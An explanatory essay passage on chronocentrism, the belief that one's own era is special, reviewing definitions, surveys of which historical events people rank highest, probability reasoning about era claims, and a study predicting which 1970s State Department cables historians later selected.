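# Chronocentrism and the psychology of believing one's own era is special

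## What is chronocentrism, and what would show that it is a bias?

Chronocentrism is the belief that one's own time is more important than other times. In his 2011 blog post *Chronocentrism*, the economist Marc Bellemare wrote that it is to time what ethnocentrism is to ethnicity. People express the belief when they call the coming election the most important ever, say that technology has never moved so fast, or expect history to end within their lifetimes. Some of them may be right, so showing that the belief is widespread is not enough to show that it is a bias.

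### The word and its uses

The sociologist Jib Fowles coined the word "chronocentrism" in February 1974, in an article for the journal *Futures*. He used it for the belief that one's own times are "paramount" and that other periods "pale in comparison". The British journalist Tom Standage later described the idea more critically in *The Victorian Internet* (1998), his history of the electric telegraph, as the "egotism" of supposing one's own generation "poised on the very cusp of history". Standage was writing while the web was new, and he thought the awe it inspired was provincial. He argued that if any generation felt the full force of a communications revolution, it was the nineteenth-century generation that first lived with the telegraph.

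In research on age at work that predates Standage's book, the related word chronocentricity has the narrower meaning of seeing value only in one's own age group, as when younger managers think poorly of older employees' abilities. Lyon and Pollard (1997), in *Perceptions of the older employee*, studied this problem by comparing the answers that 221 management students with work experience gave in 1995 with the results of a 1992 survey by the Institute of Personnel Management. The aim was to see whether a new generation of managers thought differently about age. Chronocentricity in this sense is a form of ageism between generations who work together, and has little to do with where the present stands in history.

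Fowles's definition of chronocentrism leaves open whether one's own era really is special, whereas Standage's includes the word "egotism", so nobody who was right about their own era could count as chronocentric. Fowles's neutral definition is more useful for research because evidence can then determine whether the belief is wrong.

### Snobbery about the past, and judging it by present standards

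Writers often confuse chronocentrism with chronological snobbery, the assumption that the thinking of earlier times is inferior because it is earlier. The literary scholar C. S. Lewis and his friend the philosopher Owen Barfield coined the phrase. Lewis had dismissed Barfield's religious views as out of date, but Barfield persuaded him that this was no objection, and that one has to find out whether anyone ever refuted an old idea or whether it merely went out of fashion. *Chronological Snobbery*, an article on a website about Barfield's work, illustrates the attitude with Ranger, a young physicist in Barfield's book *Worlds Apart*. Ranger holds that three or four hundred years ago "the human mind suddenly woke up", and that everything people thought before then is discredited. He looks down on earlier thought, but he places the turning point in the age of Copernicus and Galileo, centuries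 before his own birth.

Lewis (1954), by contrast, made a very large claim for his own period without contempt for earlier ones. In *De Descriptione Temporum*, his inaugural lecture at Cambridge, he argued that the greatest division in the history of the West falls between the age of Jane Austen and his own day. He said that he belonged more to the old culture than to the new, and compared himself to a dinosaur that his students might find useful to observe.

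The other related concept is presentism, historians' term for judging the past by present standards. Lynn Hunt, then president of the American Historical Association, complained (2002) that it encourages self-congratulation, since modern readers look good beside Greeks who kept slaves or a racist David Hume. But a person can judge the past this way and still think the present is unremarkable. Hunt's students saw this when she taught them Hegel, the German philosopher who held that later ages are better placed to see the truth. They quickly noticed that their successors would have the same advantage over them.

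Hunt also used "presentism" for the drift of historians' interest toward recent times. The sociologist Paul Rock (2005) described a similar pattern in *Chronocentrism and British criminology*. He used a citation study and detailed observations from British criminologists, and found that they tend to ignore writings more than about fifteen years old. Rock called this chronocentrism, but the label fits loosely, because a scholar may skip the literature of the 1980s for lack of time, without having any opinion about the importance of the present.

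### Three claims that come apart

An era claim is any claim that the present period is exceptional. People tend to conflate three such claims: that the present is unusually important, that change is now faster than ever, and that the present is a final turning point, after which the old pattern of history no longer holds. Even definitions of chronocentrism vary in which claim they describe. Fowles's "paramount" refers to importance, while Standage's "cusp" suggests a turning point. In *Do We Live in a Time of Unprecedented Change?*, an extract from a 2001 book, the American entrepreneur Gary Hoover describes chronocentric people as thinking their era is "the most important or most dynamic time ever", which covers both importance and speed.

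A period can be important even if little seems to change at the time. Lewis traced nearly all the larger changes that came later to the scientific advance of the late seventeenth century, when the Royal Society began its work and scholars generally accepted that the Earth goes round the Sun. But he thought that throughout the eighteenth century people were still mainly interested in ethics, rhetoric and law, because science dealt mostly with inanimate things and yielded few technologies.

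A period of rapid change need not be a final turning point in history. Hoover's example is the American home in the 1920s. Between 1920 and 1930, the share of US households with a car rose from 26% to 60%, with electric light from 35% to 68%, with an indoor toilet from 20% to 51%, and with a radio from zero to 46%. Hoover gives no source for these figures and no matching figures for personal computers or the internet, so they cannot show whether daily life changed faster in the 1920s than in the 1990s. They do make it plausible that it changed very fast in a decade that nobody now regards as history's final turning point.

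People can also believe they live at a final turning point without believing that change is rapid. Hunt remarks that people in the twelfth century did not think of themselves as living in a "middle" age, except perhaps in relation to the Second Coming. A villager could expect Christ's return within a few years while farming much as his grandfather had. Bellemare adds modern cases, including Francis Fukuyama's *The End of History and the Last Man*, which treats liberal capitalist democracy as history's destination. A world that had reached that destination might well see less upheaval than before.

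The distinction matters because evidence against one claim may not count against the others. If Hoover is right that earlier technologies spread as quickly as computers did, that weakens the claim about speed, but it doesn't show that computers are unimportant.

### Why a common belief is not yet a bias

A standard objection to claims of living in a special era is that every generation makes them. Hoover writes that he is "sure that generations before us felt the same way", but offers no evidence. Even if he is right, whether those generations were mistaken depends on what they believed. At most one generation can live at the final turning point, so if every generation believes it does, nearly all are wrong. But every generation could be right that change is faster than ever before if change keeps accelerating, just as a growing child can correctly say each year that she has never been so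 tall.

A bias is an error that leans consistently in one direction, and identifying an error requires a standard of correctness. Right after reaching his conclusion about Jane Austen, Lewis asked himself whether it might be an illusion of perspective. To someone standing beside a telegraph post, the gap to the next post looks longer than all the remaining gaps put together. That person can check by walking the distance, but Lewis admitted that nobody can measure periods of history that way, and that he could only give his reasons.

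He gave four reasons of unequal strength. He thought the weakest was the change in politics from rulers who wanted their subjects quiet to leaders who want them excited. In the arts, he judged modern poetry new in a way no earlier poetry had been: seven critics had recently discussed a short poem by T. S. Eliot, by then some thirty years old, without agreeing on what it meant. In religion, he thought the decline of Christianity was a larger change than its arrival, since pagans and Christians at least both worshipped. His "trump card" was the coming of machines, which he ranked with the change from stone to bronze or from herding to farming. His judgment of poetry, which he called the art he loved best, rests heavily on his own taste, and an illusion of perspective could easily have shaped it. Machines are better evidence because other people can count them and measure what they do.

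Where researchers cannot directly measure how special an era is, they have substitutes. They can compare what people called historic at the time with what historians later singled out. They can measure the thing in dispute, such as how quickly households adopt a new device, or check dated predictions against what happened. They can also look for inconsistency. If surveys found that people in every generation gave their own lifetimes the largest share of history, some of them would have to be wrong, even if no one could say who. None of these substitutes is perfect. Later historians most resemble neutral judges, but they live in a period too, and Hunt complained that historians' attention drifts toward their own.

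People can make two errors by any such standard. One is a false alarm, which means calling something historic when it is not. Bellemare gives an example from the weeks in 2011 when the world's population reached seven billion and many commentators announced an era of starvation. The population has since passed eight billion without the general famine they predicted. The other error is a miss, which means overlooking something that later proves historic. An educated Londoner of 1690 who thought the Royal Society was just a gentlemen's pastime would have made this error, if Lewis was right about what grew out of it.

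Mistaking an ordinary era for an exceptional one can do harm, and so can the opposite mistake. Bellemare worried that people who believe in a population threshold will accept drastic limits on how many children others may have, and he called "this time it's different" the most dangerous words in the English language. But someone who never believes those words will miss every real turning point along with the false alarms. People who lived through the spread of farming or the first decades of steam power, for example, would have been wrong to think their times were ordinary.

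### Base rates and likelihood ratios

Two ideas from probability help in weighing the errors. The base rate is how often something is true across the whole group of cases. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose that 10 out of 100 eras were exceptional (a base rate of 10%), and that people called their own era exceptional in 9 of those 10 and in 45 of the 90 ordinary ones.

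| | People call their era exceptional | People do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptional eras | 9 | 1 (a miss) | 10 |
| Ordinary eras | 45 (false alarms) | 45 | 90 |

People make the claim in 90% of exceptional eras and 50% of ordinary ones. Of the 54 eras in which they made it, 9 were exceptional, or about 17%. Multiplying the starting odds of 1:9 by the likelihood ratio of 1.8 (90 divided by 50) gives 1:5, which is the same answer. The claim is therefore weak evidence, since it raises the probability that an era is exceptional only from 10% to about 17%.

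Now suppose people were more chronocentric and called their era exceptional in 81 of the 90 ordinary eras. That is 90%, the same rate as in the exceptional ones, so the likelihood ratio would fall to 1 and the probability that their era is exceptional would stay at 10%. A bias of this kind makes people's belief that their era is exceptional worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make that belief evidence that their era is ordinary. It also doesn't weaken evidence that is independent of popular opinion. If a measurement gave a particular result in 9 of the 10 exceptional eras and 9 of the 90 ordinary ones, that result would have a likelihood ratio of 9, and finding it would raise the probability from 10% to 50%.

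A list of past false alarms fills in only one cell of the table. To judge how much evidence an era claim provides, one also needs to know how often people in ordinary times made no such claim, and how often people in exceptional times noticed. If people had noticed only 5 of the 10 exceptional eras, the original 45 false alarms would have brought the likelihood ratio down to 1, and neither a claim nor its absence would have been evidence about whether an era was exceptional.

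The base rate of important eras is harder to estimate for real history than in an invented example, because there is no agreed list of eras and the estimate depends on whether one considers centuries, generations or the whole span of the human species. The essayist Freddie deBoer's temporal Copernican principle is that people should assume they do not live in a particularly important period, which amounts to setting the base rate very low.

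### The claim about AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The claim that it is about to arrive is an era claim, mainly about importance. Many people who make this claim also expect change to become faster than ever, and some expect a final turning point, but the definition requires neither. It compares AI with past changes, much as Lewis compared machines with bronze and farming.

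The claim that AI is about to transform the world can be wrong about how large the change will be or when it will come. Someone who correctly foresees a transformation but expects it fifty years too soon has still raised a false alarm about the present. The people who make the claim also live in the period they are judging, as Lewis did when he compared the telegraph posts. How far should the known biases in people's judgement of their own era lower confidence in the claim?

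## Do people give their own lifetimes too much weight in history?

When researchers ask people to name the most important events in history, most of the answers date from the last century or so. This is weaker evidence of chronocentrism than it seems, because many of those events happened before the respondents were born, and older people tend to name events from their youth rather than the present.

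### One century out of ten

Liu, Paez and colleagues surveyed university students in 12 countries, including China, India, Brazil, Russia and East Timor, between 2003 and 2006 for *Representing World History in the 21st Century* (2009). The students named the five people born in the last 1,000 years who had had the most impact on world history, good or bad, and the seven events they would teach in a seminar on world history. On average, 72% of the events and 78% of the people were from the twentieth or twenty-first century, and another 7% of the events and 9% of the people were from the nineteenth.

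Students in ten of the 12 countries named World War II more often than any other event, and students in eight named Hitler more often than any other person. The share of events from after 1900 ranged from 62% in Russia to 96% in East Timor. Having an ancient civilisation made little difference. The Chinese and Indian lists of most-named events together contained only three from before 1900.

The survey extended a 2005 study in which Liu and other colleagues put the same questions to six Asian and six Western samples, mostly in the 1990s. There too, more than two-thirds of the events and people came from the previous hundred years. The French Revolution was among the leading events in eight of the earlier samples but only three of the later ones, while 9/11 appeared in nine of the later samples. Liu and colleagues concluded that recent wars had displaced older events in people's picture of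 history. But the later study covered different countries, which may explain some of the change.

These results show that students gave great weight to recent history, but not that they gave great weight to their own lifetimes. Their average age was between 20 and 26 in every country, so most were born around 1980. Of the ten events that Portuguese students named most often, only 9/11, the Iraq War and the fall of the Berlin Wall had happened since then. The others included both world wars, the Industrial Revolution and the Portuguese voyages of discovery.

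The people respondents named are better evidence of a bias toward the present. On average, 16% were figures of the twenty-first century, which was at most six years old at the time. George W. Bush and Einstein each made the list of leading figures in seven of the 12 countries, and only Hitler appeared on more lists. Placing Bush among the five most influential people of a thousand years would be hard to defend, and is probably the clearest case in these surveys of overrating the present.

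### What Americans named before and after 9/11

Surveying students once cannot show how such judgments change as events recede. The best source for that is a question the University of Michigan has asked national samples of Americans since 1985. Interviewers ask people to name one or two national or world events or changes since about 1930 that they consider "especially important". The sociologists Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott published the 1985 results in 1989. *Cohorts, Chronology, and Collective Memories* (Schuman and Rodgers, 2004) compared those results with two later surveys, one from the year before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and one from the months just after. The three surveys sampled 1,410, 3,884 and 894 people, respectively.

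| Percentage naming each event | 1985 | 2000–01 | After 9/11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World War II | 26.0 | 19.7 | 28.2 |
| Vietnam War | 19.6 | 7.6 | 10.2 |
| Space exploration | 11.3 | 6.5 | 2.8 |
| Great Depression | 5.0 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Computers and the internet | 3.5 | 9.9 | 4.8 |
| End of communism | – | 10.6 | 3.2 |
| 9/11 attacks | – | – | 47.4 |

Survey respondents did not simply favour the latest events. In 2000, Americans named World War II almost twice as often as the end of communism, although the war had ended 55 years earlier and the Soviet Union had collapsed within the previous decade. Even in the weeks after 9/11, more than half of respondents did not mention the attacks.

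Mentions of the end of communism fell from 10.6% to 3.2%, although nothing about the collapse of the Soviet Union had changed in those months. Part of the fall may be reasonable, since respondents could give only two answers and someone who thought 9/11 more important had to drop something. But if that were the whole explanation, mentions of other old events should have fallen too, and mentions of World War II, Vietnam and the Depression all rose. Among people born in 1948 or later, who had no memory of World War II, the share naming it rose from 17.9% to 26.1%. Schuman and Rodgers suggest that commentators had reminded people of the war by comparing the attacks with Pearl Harbor. The Cold War had no similar event to compare with the attacks, and it had few of the films and memorials that keep other wars familiar.

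Answers about technology were especially unstable. Mentions of computers and the internet nearly tripled between 1985 and 2000, as personal computers spread to about half of American homes, and then halved after 9/11. The attacks may not have been the only reason, since mentions were already drifting down during the earlier survey, when internet stocks were collapsing. The researchers also interviewed 610 of the respondents twice, about six months apart, and found that 61% of those who first named World War II named it again, compared with only 18% of those who first named computers.

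Some events fade from memory even when no dramatic new event replaces them. In 1985, only 2.5% of respondents mentioned Watergate, the scandal that brought down President Nixon, and in 2000 well under 1% did.

### The pull of one's youth

Age explains much of the disagreement about which events matter. Public events leave the strongest lasting impression on people between roughly 10 and 30, their "critical years". Schuman and Rodgers tested this idea on the assassination of President Kennedy in 1963, defining the critical years as 12 to 29. In 1985, people who had been that age in 1963 had about three times the odds of everyone else of naming the assassination as an important event, after allowing for education, gender and race. In 2000, they still had 2.4 times the odds of everyone else. People who had been 30 or older in 1963 also lived through the assassination, but they seldom named it.

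The same pattern held for World War II, Vietnam, the end of communism and the 1991 Gulf War. In the 2000 survey, only nine years after the Gulf War, hardly anyone over 40 mentioned it. In the months after 9/11, Americans born before 1938 named World War II at least as often as the attacks. The oldest groups were small, but it is hard to describe those respondents as chronocentric.

Schuman and his colleagues favour the explanation that the first great public event a person experiences becomes the standard for judging later ones. Someone who was 20 during World War II already had a very high standard by 1963. Small children knew too little of the world for most events to register.

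Some events don't follow this age pattern. Americans of all ages were about equally likely to name the 1969 moon landing. *The Conversion of Generational Effects into Collective Memories* (Schuman and Corning, 2016) also describes a survey in which Lithuanians across a very wide range of ages named their country's recovery of independence in 1990–91, probably because it changed their daily lives. The age pattern may therefore be clearest for events that most people watch from a distance.

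Koppel and Berntsen found that people expect this pattern in other lives as well. *Introducing the Youth Bias* (Jarrett, 2014) reports that the two psychologists asked 200 Americans to picture a typical infant and estimate how old that person would be at what they would consider the most important public event of their lifetime. About 80% chose an age between 11 and 30, according to The New Republic, though those 20 years make up only about a quarter of a typical life. The psychologists called this expectation the youth bias.

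On that wording, the answers may have been right. If events in the critical years leave the deepest mark, most people probably will consider something from their youth the most important event of their lives. In a more telling experiment, another 198 people answered the question without the words about what the infant would think, and they too mostly chose ages 11 to 30. This answer is a mistake, because the timing of wars and assassinations does not depend on any particular infant's age. Koppel, quoted in The New Republic, suggests that people generalise from private life, where they expect marriage and children in young adulthood. Koppel (2020) later reported in *The Cultural, Conceptual, and Methodological Robustness of the Youth Bias* that the bias towards youth held up across cultures and methods.

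People also tend to place their country's best days in their youth. Taylor, Burton-Wood and Garry (2017), in *America was Great When Nationally Relevant Events Occurred*, asked 496 Americans to name the year America was greatest and explain why. About 38.5% pointed to one of ten major national events, most often the Declaration of Independence or World War II. Of the rest, 60% picked a year when they were 20 or younger. A second survey of 498 people gave similar results.

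The 60% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because half of the participants were 35 or younger, and a 35-year-old who picked a year of life at random would land in the first 20 more than half the time. Participants over 30 provide better evidence. They had all lived through their twenties, but they chose years from their childhood and teens more often. To check whether more had really happened in those years, Taylor and colleagues removed everyone who cited a major national event. The pattern remained, and many of the remaining participants had praised a whole era. Still, people can think a year was important without thinking it was great. In a separate survey, 69% of participants listed 9/11 among the events that had shaped America's identity, but fewer than 1% gave it as the reason for America's greatest year.

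Preferring the time of one's youth is different from preferring the present, but the two can't be told apart in young people. This limits what the 12-country survey can show, since all of its participants were students. Liu and colleagues expected that older adults would have given the Cold War more weight. A 70-year-old with the same psychology as those students might well think that the decisive events of history took place 50 years ago, and would then be more likely to overlook a turning point in the present than to imagine one.

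### How 9/11 had aged by 2026

In 2004, Schuman and Rodgers predicted that 9/11 would stay most prominent for people who had been in their critical years in 2001. Schuman and Corning tested this with a survey of 491 Americans in early 2015. Of those who were 10 to 30 at the time of the attacks, 36% named them as especially important, compared with 17% of older people and 20% of younger ones. The gap with older people is statistically significant, but the gap with younger people is based on only 35 respondents and narrowly misses the usual threshold.

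People can remember an event in detail without ranking it among the two most important since 1930, so the 17% figure does not mean that older Americans had forgotten the attacks. ThePrint reported that in 2026 the Pew Research Center found that 93% of adults who had been at least 10 years old in 2001 remembered where they were or what they were doing when they heard the news.

Other polls have asked only about people's own lifetimes, which makes recent events look more dominant. When Pew asked 2,025 adults in 2016 to list the ten most significant events of their lives, 76% included 9/11, 40% the election of Barack Obama, and 22% the technological revolution, according to Newser. Deane, Duggan and Morin, who wrote Pew's report, cautioned that younger adults had fewer events to choose from.

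A similar poll from August 2026 shows a much weaker age pattern than the 2015 survey did. In Ipsos' *Americans believe the 9/11 attacks had major impact across the world* (2026), 47% of adults named the attacks among the most important historic events of their lifetimes, and 31% named COVID-19. Among people aged 35 to 49, who had all been in or close to their critical years in 2001, 56% named 9/11, but so did 51% of those aged 50 to 64 and 50% of those over 65. The question excluded events before a respondent's birth, so most people over 65 could not name World War II, and the approaching 25th anniversary may have reminded people of all ages of the attacks. Only 33% of adults under 35 named 9/11, but about two-fifths of that age group were born after the attacks.

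Another poll that month produced a different ranking. Change Research (2026) asked 2,045 registered voters what had had the greatest impact on the United States over the past two decades. The election and re-election of Donald Trump came first with 41%, followed by COVID-19 with 34% and 9/11 with 19%, although 9/11 had happened almost 25 years earlier and so fell outside the period. The two polls differed in the period they covered and in whether they asked about importance or impact. Those differences, rather than a change in opinion over a few weeks, moved 9/11 from first place to third.

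### Did the last century simply matter more?

None of this shows that people are wrong to favour recent history. The twentieth century included two world wars and the invention of nuclear weapons, and far more people were alive to shape events and be affected by them. Rough population estimates imply that about 40% of all the years people have lived since 1000 came after 1900. Someone who gave each year of human life equal weight would therefore draw about 40% of their answers from that period. The students drew 78% of their influential people from it, about twice that share.

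That gap doesn't measure bias, because equal weight per year of life is only one possible standard. A century with aircraft and radio may have had more events of worldwide importance per person alive. But earlier events have had longer to produce consequences. Columbus's voyage has been reshaping two continents for over 500 years, whereas the Iraq War was only months old when the first students answered.

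Respondents also know recent history better. In the American surveys, people with the most education were about four times as likely to name World War II as those who had not finished high school. In East Timor, where war and occupation had repeatedly interrupted the students' schooling, almost every event they named was recent. That fits the idea that people name events from the news when they have learned little history. But East Timor had also just become a state, and many of its students' answers concerned the struggle for independence. Students in eight of the 12 countries named the founding of their own state or regime as a leading event in world history. Most modern states are less than 200 years old, so national feeling alone would lead students to name more recent events.

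An open question also captures only what comes to mind, so it can make people look blind to a change whose importance they would readily acknowledge if someone mentioned it. In a 1986 experiment by Schuman and Scott, described by Schuman and Rodgers, half of a national sample answered the usual open question, and only 1.4% of them mentioned the computer. The other half chose the most important event from a list of five: World War II, space exploration, the Kennedy assassination, the Vietnam War and the invention of the computer. Of these, 29.9% chose the computer, more than chose anything else. People thought the computer mattered a great deal, but it had not occurred to them as an "event".

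When the researchers excluded the computer, the other four events received similar shares under both versions of the question. This suggests that ease of recall does not distort every comparison. But all five events fell within about 50 years, so the experiment cannot show whether more people would choose the French Revolution or the printing press if they saw them on a list.

### How to separate the explanations

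A better study would give people of all ages a list of events from several centuries. Some participants would see only the names, and others would also read a short account of what each event changed. Everyone would judge the events by the same stated standard, such as how many lives each event altered. If the preference for recent events disappeared once people saw the list, the cause would be that recent events are easier to recall. If it disappeared only among those who read the accounts, the cause would be lack of knowledge.

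A preference that survived both versions could still be correct. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the survey decades later and compare the rankings of events that appear in both surveys. Finding that people in 2055 also favoured their own last hundred years would not be enough, because history might really be growing more eventful. But if World War I really mattered more than the French Revolution, its lead should not shrink just because both are another 50 years in the past. New knowledge about the consequences of events could change the rankings, but without a bias it should raise more recent events about as often as it lowers them. If more recent events regularly fall relative to older ones, people were overrating them when they were fresh. Researchers have used American diplomatic cables to test a different question, whether contemporaries notice what historians later single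 out.

The Michigan surveys allow a rough version of this comparison. Between 1985 and 2000, mentions of the Vietnam War fell by 61%, of the Kennedy assassination by about half, and of space exploration by 42%. Mentions of World War II fell by only 24%, and mentions of the Depression rose. Mentions of the more recent events mostly declined relative to the older ones, as one would expect if people had been overrating recent events in 1985. Civil rights is an exception, since mentions of it fell by only about 16%. Schuman and Rodgers also suspect that the stock market's troubles in 2000 revived interest in the Depression. A handful of events over 15 years cannot establish how large the bias is, but they suggest that some of the weight people give to recent events is temporary.

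## Can people tell at the time which events will prove historic?

Recognising a historic event while it is happening is harder than ranking past ones, because most of its consequences are still to come. The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in 1965 that even a perfectly informed observer could not know an event's significance at the time. A later study of American diplomatic cables found that officials' markings helped predict which cables historians would select decades later, but that historians did not select most of the cables that looked important.

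### Danto's ideal chronicler

Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything that happens as soon as it happens, even in other people's minds, and instantly writes it all down. The record would be complete and accurate, yet it would lack much of what a history book contains. In 1618, rebels in Prague threw two of the emperor's governors out of a window. The Chronicler could record the fall and the motives of everyone in the room, but not that the Thirty Years War had begun, because nobody could know then that it would last 30 years. Danto used the term "narrative sentence" for a description of an event that refers to later events. Historians constantly use such sentences, and most statements about an event's significance are narrative sentences.

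According to *Danto's Dialectic*, a study of his philosophy, Danto held that the conditions that seem to limit historical knowledge also make it possible. Because historians live later, they can know things about 1618 that no witness knew.

*What did Danto show?*, a recent philosophy preprint, distinguishes two reasons why people may miss the significance of what is in front of them. One is that the future is still open. In Prague in 1618, no available idea could have settled how long the coming war would last. The other is that people lack the concept they need. In 1831, Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours searching a Welsh valley for fossils and failed to notice the scratched rocks and moraines that a glacier had left all around them. Darwin later wrote that the evidence was as plain as that of a burnt-down house. With the right concept, he could have recognized it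 that same afternoon.

The preprint concludes that Danto's argument has little practical importance, since everyone already knows that later events and ideas may change how we explain the present. That seems right for deciding how to act. Danto showed that nobody can be certain of an event's significance in advance, but people can still make good estimates. Someone in Prague could reasonably have thought a long war likely. People immediately called the moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall historic, and most still do.

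The argument also applies to people who think their own time is ordinary, because they too are assuming something about what comes next. It has less force against the claim that change is now faster than ever than against the claim that the present is a final turning point, which depends entirely on the future. The claim about the pace of change depends only on the present and the past, which the Chronicler would know in full.

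### Two million cables

The ideal test of people's estimates would have experts rate events as they happened and another team rate the same events decades later. In *Predicting history* (2019), Risi, Sharma and three colleagues, including the historian Matthew Connelly and the social scientist Duncan Watts, avoided the wait by using 1,952,029 cables sent between the US State Department and its posts abroad from 1973 to 1979. The department began storing cables electronically in 1973, and 1979 was the last year then open to researchers. Most of the cables dealt with routine matters such as travel schedules and embassy social functions.

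Decades later, the department's historians selected 1,723 of these cables, or 0.09%, for *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official published record of American foreign policy. The study used this selection as its measure of which cables proved historic.

Nobody in the 1970s had rated the cables for historical importance, so the researchers built a score from the way officials had labelled and handled them. They read hundreds of cables closely, chose 22 features, and gave each a weight from −10 up to 10 or 20 (the paper gives both upper limits). A cable's score was the sum of the weights of its features. The label "Cherokee", which marked a cable for the president or the secretary of state, raised the score, as did a secret classification or an "eyes only" instruction, while tags for administrative business lowered it.

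To approximate Danto's Chronicler, the researchers also built a machine-learning model that used the text of the cables as well as the labels. They first used software to sort the vocabulary into 500 topics, groups of words that tend to occur together. They then fitted boosted decision trees, a method that adds sets of simple yes-or-no rules one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They trained the model on the cables of 1973 to 1978 and the historians' choices among them, then tested it, without further training, on the cables of 1979.

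The model was a poor stand-in for the Chronicler. It had only the cables, while the Chronicler knows everything that happens as it happens. It had also learned from choices that historians made decades after the events, which the Chronicler could not know. An official in 1979, for example, could not have known that later historians would take a particular interest in Iraq or arms control.

### What the scores got right and wrong in 1979

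Both methods gave each cable a number, which the researchers turned into a prediction by setting a cutoff. A cable above the cutoff counted as "historic". These are the results for 1979, with three measures calculated from them:

| | Score from officials' labels | Machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (flagged and later selected) | 17 | 27 |
| False alarms (flagged, not selected) | 753 | 173 |
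| Misses (not flagged, but selected) | 151 | 141 |
| Correct rejections | 320,733 | 321,313 |
| Precision | 2.2% | 13.5% |
| Recall | 10.1% | 16.1% |
| Likelihood ratio | about 43 | about 299 |

Precision is the share of flagged cables that historians later selected. The officials' labels put 770 cables above the cutoff, and historians selected 17 of those, so precision was 17/770, or 2.2%. Recall is the share of selected cables that had been flagged. Historians selected 168 cables from 1979, so recall was 17/168, or 10.1%.

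The labels are much more informative than those figures suggest. The score flagged 10.1% of the cables that historians later selected and only 0.23% of the rest (753 of 321,486). The likelihood ratio, which is the first percentage divided by the second, is about 43. This estimate is imprecise because there were only 17 hits, and anything from about 27 to 67 would fit the data, but even a ratio of 27 would make the labels highly informative.

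Both facts are true because historic cables were so rare. Before anyone looked at the labels, the odds that a cable from 1979 would be selected were 1 to 1,914. The label's likelihood ratio of 43 raises those odds to about 1 to 44, so a labeled cable was still unlikely to be selected. If one cable in ten had been historic, a label with the same likelihood ratio would have been right about 83% of the time.

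The 98% error rate and the ratio of 43 should be read together. The label was wrong 44 times for every time it was right, but it also made selection dozens of times more likely, which suggests that officials had some idea of what mattered.

In the same study, the highest-scoring cables were four percentage points more likely to be selected by the historians than the lowest-scoring ones. That difference is about 45 times the average cable's 0.09% chance of selection. Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019) nevertheless reported that the score corresponded only weakly with the historians' choices, because the difference was only four percentage points.

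Risi and Sharma showed the effect of rarity directly. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When the researchers mixed the selected cables with an equal number of others drawn at random, the officials' labels reached an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.33 with 50 unselected cables for each selected one, 0.24 with 100, and 0.05 with the whole archive. The labels were just as informative each time, but the larger sets contained more unimportant cables that might look important.

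The lack of a flag was very weak evidence that a cable was unimportant. Historians later selected about 1 in 2,125 of the unflagged cables from 1979, compared with 1 in 1,915 of all cables that year. Nine out of ten of the cables they selected had not been flagged.

### Did officials overrate the present?

The labels produced about five times as many false alarms as misses. Connelly told Scientific American that he thought there was "a kind of narcissism of the present", and compared it to sports fans calling a game one for the history books. The table is weak evidence for this, because the officials never said how many of their cables were historic. The researchers chose the cutoff that gave the highest F1 score.

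The balance between false alarms and misses depends on how many cables pass the cutoff. If the researchers had flagged 168 cables, the number that historians selected, the two errors would have been equal, because each wrongly flagged cable would have displaced one that the historians chose. They flagged 770, so false alarms had to outnumber misses. The model flagged 200, close to the historians' 168, so its errors were more evenly split.

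A different cutoff can reverse the balance between misses and false alarms or make it far more lopsided. The researchers also tuned the model to help archivists, who would rather read some useless cables than lose important ones. Scientific American reports that this version discarded 96% of cables and kept 80% of those that historians had selected. At those rates, it would keep about 13,000 cables from 1979, of which about 134 were historic. It would miss 34 historic cables instead of 141, but 99% of the cables it flagged would be false alarms. Archivists can accept that because an unimportant cable takes little time to read.

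The table shows that the labels were a noisy guide, but to show that officials *overrated* the present, researchers would need cases in which the officials themselves had said an event would prove historic.

### Urgent cables and overlooked ones

The most confident false alarms show that the labels reflected a cable's sensitivity and urgency rather than its historical importance. Risi and Sharma read the 25 highest-scoring cables that historians had left out. Nearly all were secret, and many carried the Cherokee label or the "flash" designation for extreme urgency. The top two reported highly sensitive contacts with foreign leaders. Officials had good reason to handle such messages carefully, but a cable that needs an answer by morning may interest no one a month later.

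The model correctly rejected both of those cables, largely because it took their subject matter into account. It also ranked very high a cable from Baghdad, "Passing the Torch: Saddam Is Solidly In Charge", which had no urgent marking and went to a wide range of readers. The officials who sent it clearly understood what had happened in Iraq, but their labels did not reflect the cable's importance.

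Historians had selected one of the cables that the model ranked lowest, which concerned a review of the State Department's policy against hiring gay people. It was unclassified and marked as administrative. It was the only selected cable of its kind from those years, so the model had no similar examples to learn from. Scholars now see it as part of an important moment in the history of gay rights.

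By the end of 1950, the State Department had already dismissed 600 people on "morals charges," according to ADST's *The Lavender Scare* (2015), a collection of diplomats' recollections. In 1973, a federal judge ruled that sexual orientation alone could not justify dismissal from federal employment. Officials who handled the review therefore knew that the policy mattered to the people it excluded, and had some reason to expect change. They may not have foreseen that diplomatic historians would care about it.

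Historians' interests change. In the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1977–1980, Volume XXVIII* (2016), on the organisation of foreign policy, 65 of the 249 documents concern employment equity at the State Department. An editor in 1950 would probably have found that proportion strange. So an observer can miss a historic event by misjudging its consequences or by failing to predict what later generations will value.

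The two methods mostly found different cables. Of the 17 found using the officials' labels, only three were also among the model's 27. Together the methods found 41 of the 168 selected cables and missed about three-quarters.

Risi and Sharma conclude that Danto was substantively correct, though they reject the extreme view that historical significance is entirely unpredictable. Their results fit his argument but can't confirm it. The model may have failed because the future was open, because the cables left out relevant facts, or because historians' choices are partly a matter of taste. A test of this kind couldn't refute Danto either, since his point was about what a person can know, and a correct guess, whether lucky or well-founded, would not contradict it.

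### How good is the historians' verdict?

The 98% figure also depends on treating the historians' selection as correct. Emily Erikson, a sociologist not involved in the study, pointed out to Scientific American that it reflects the subjective judgment of a few people. There are also more specific reasons to think 98% is too high.

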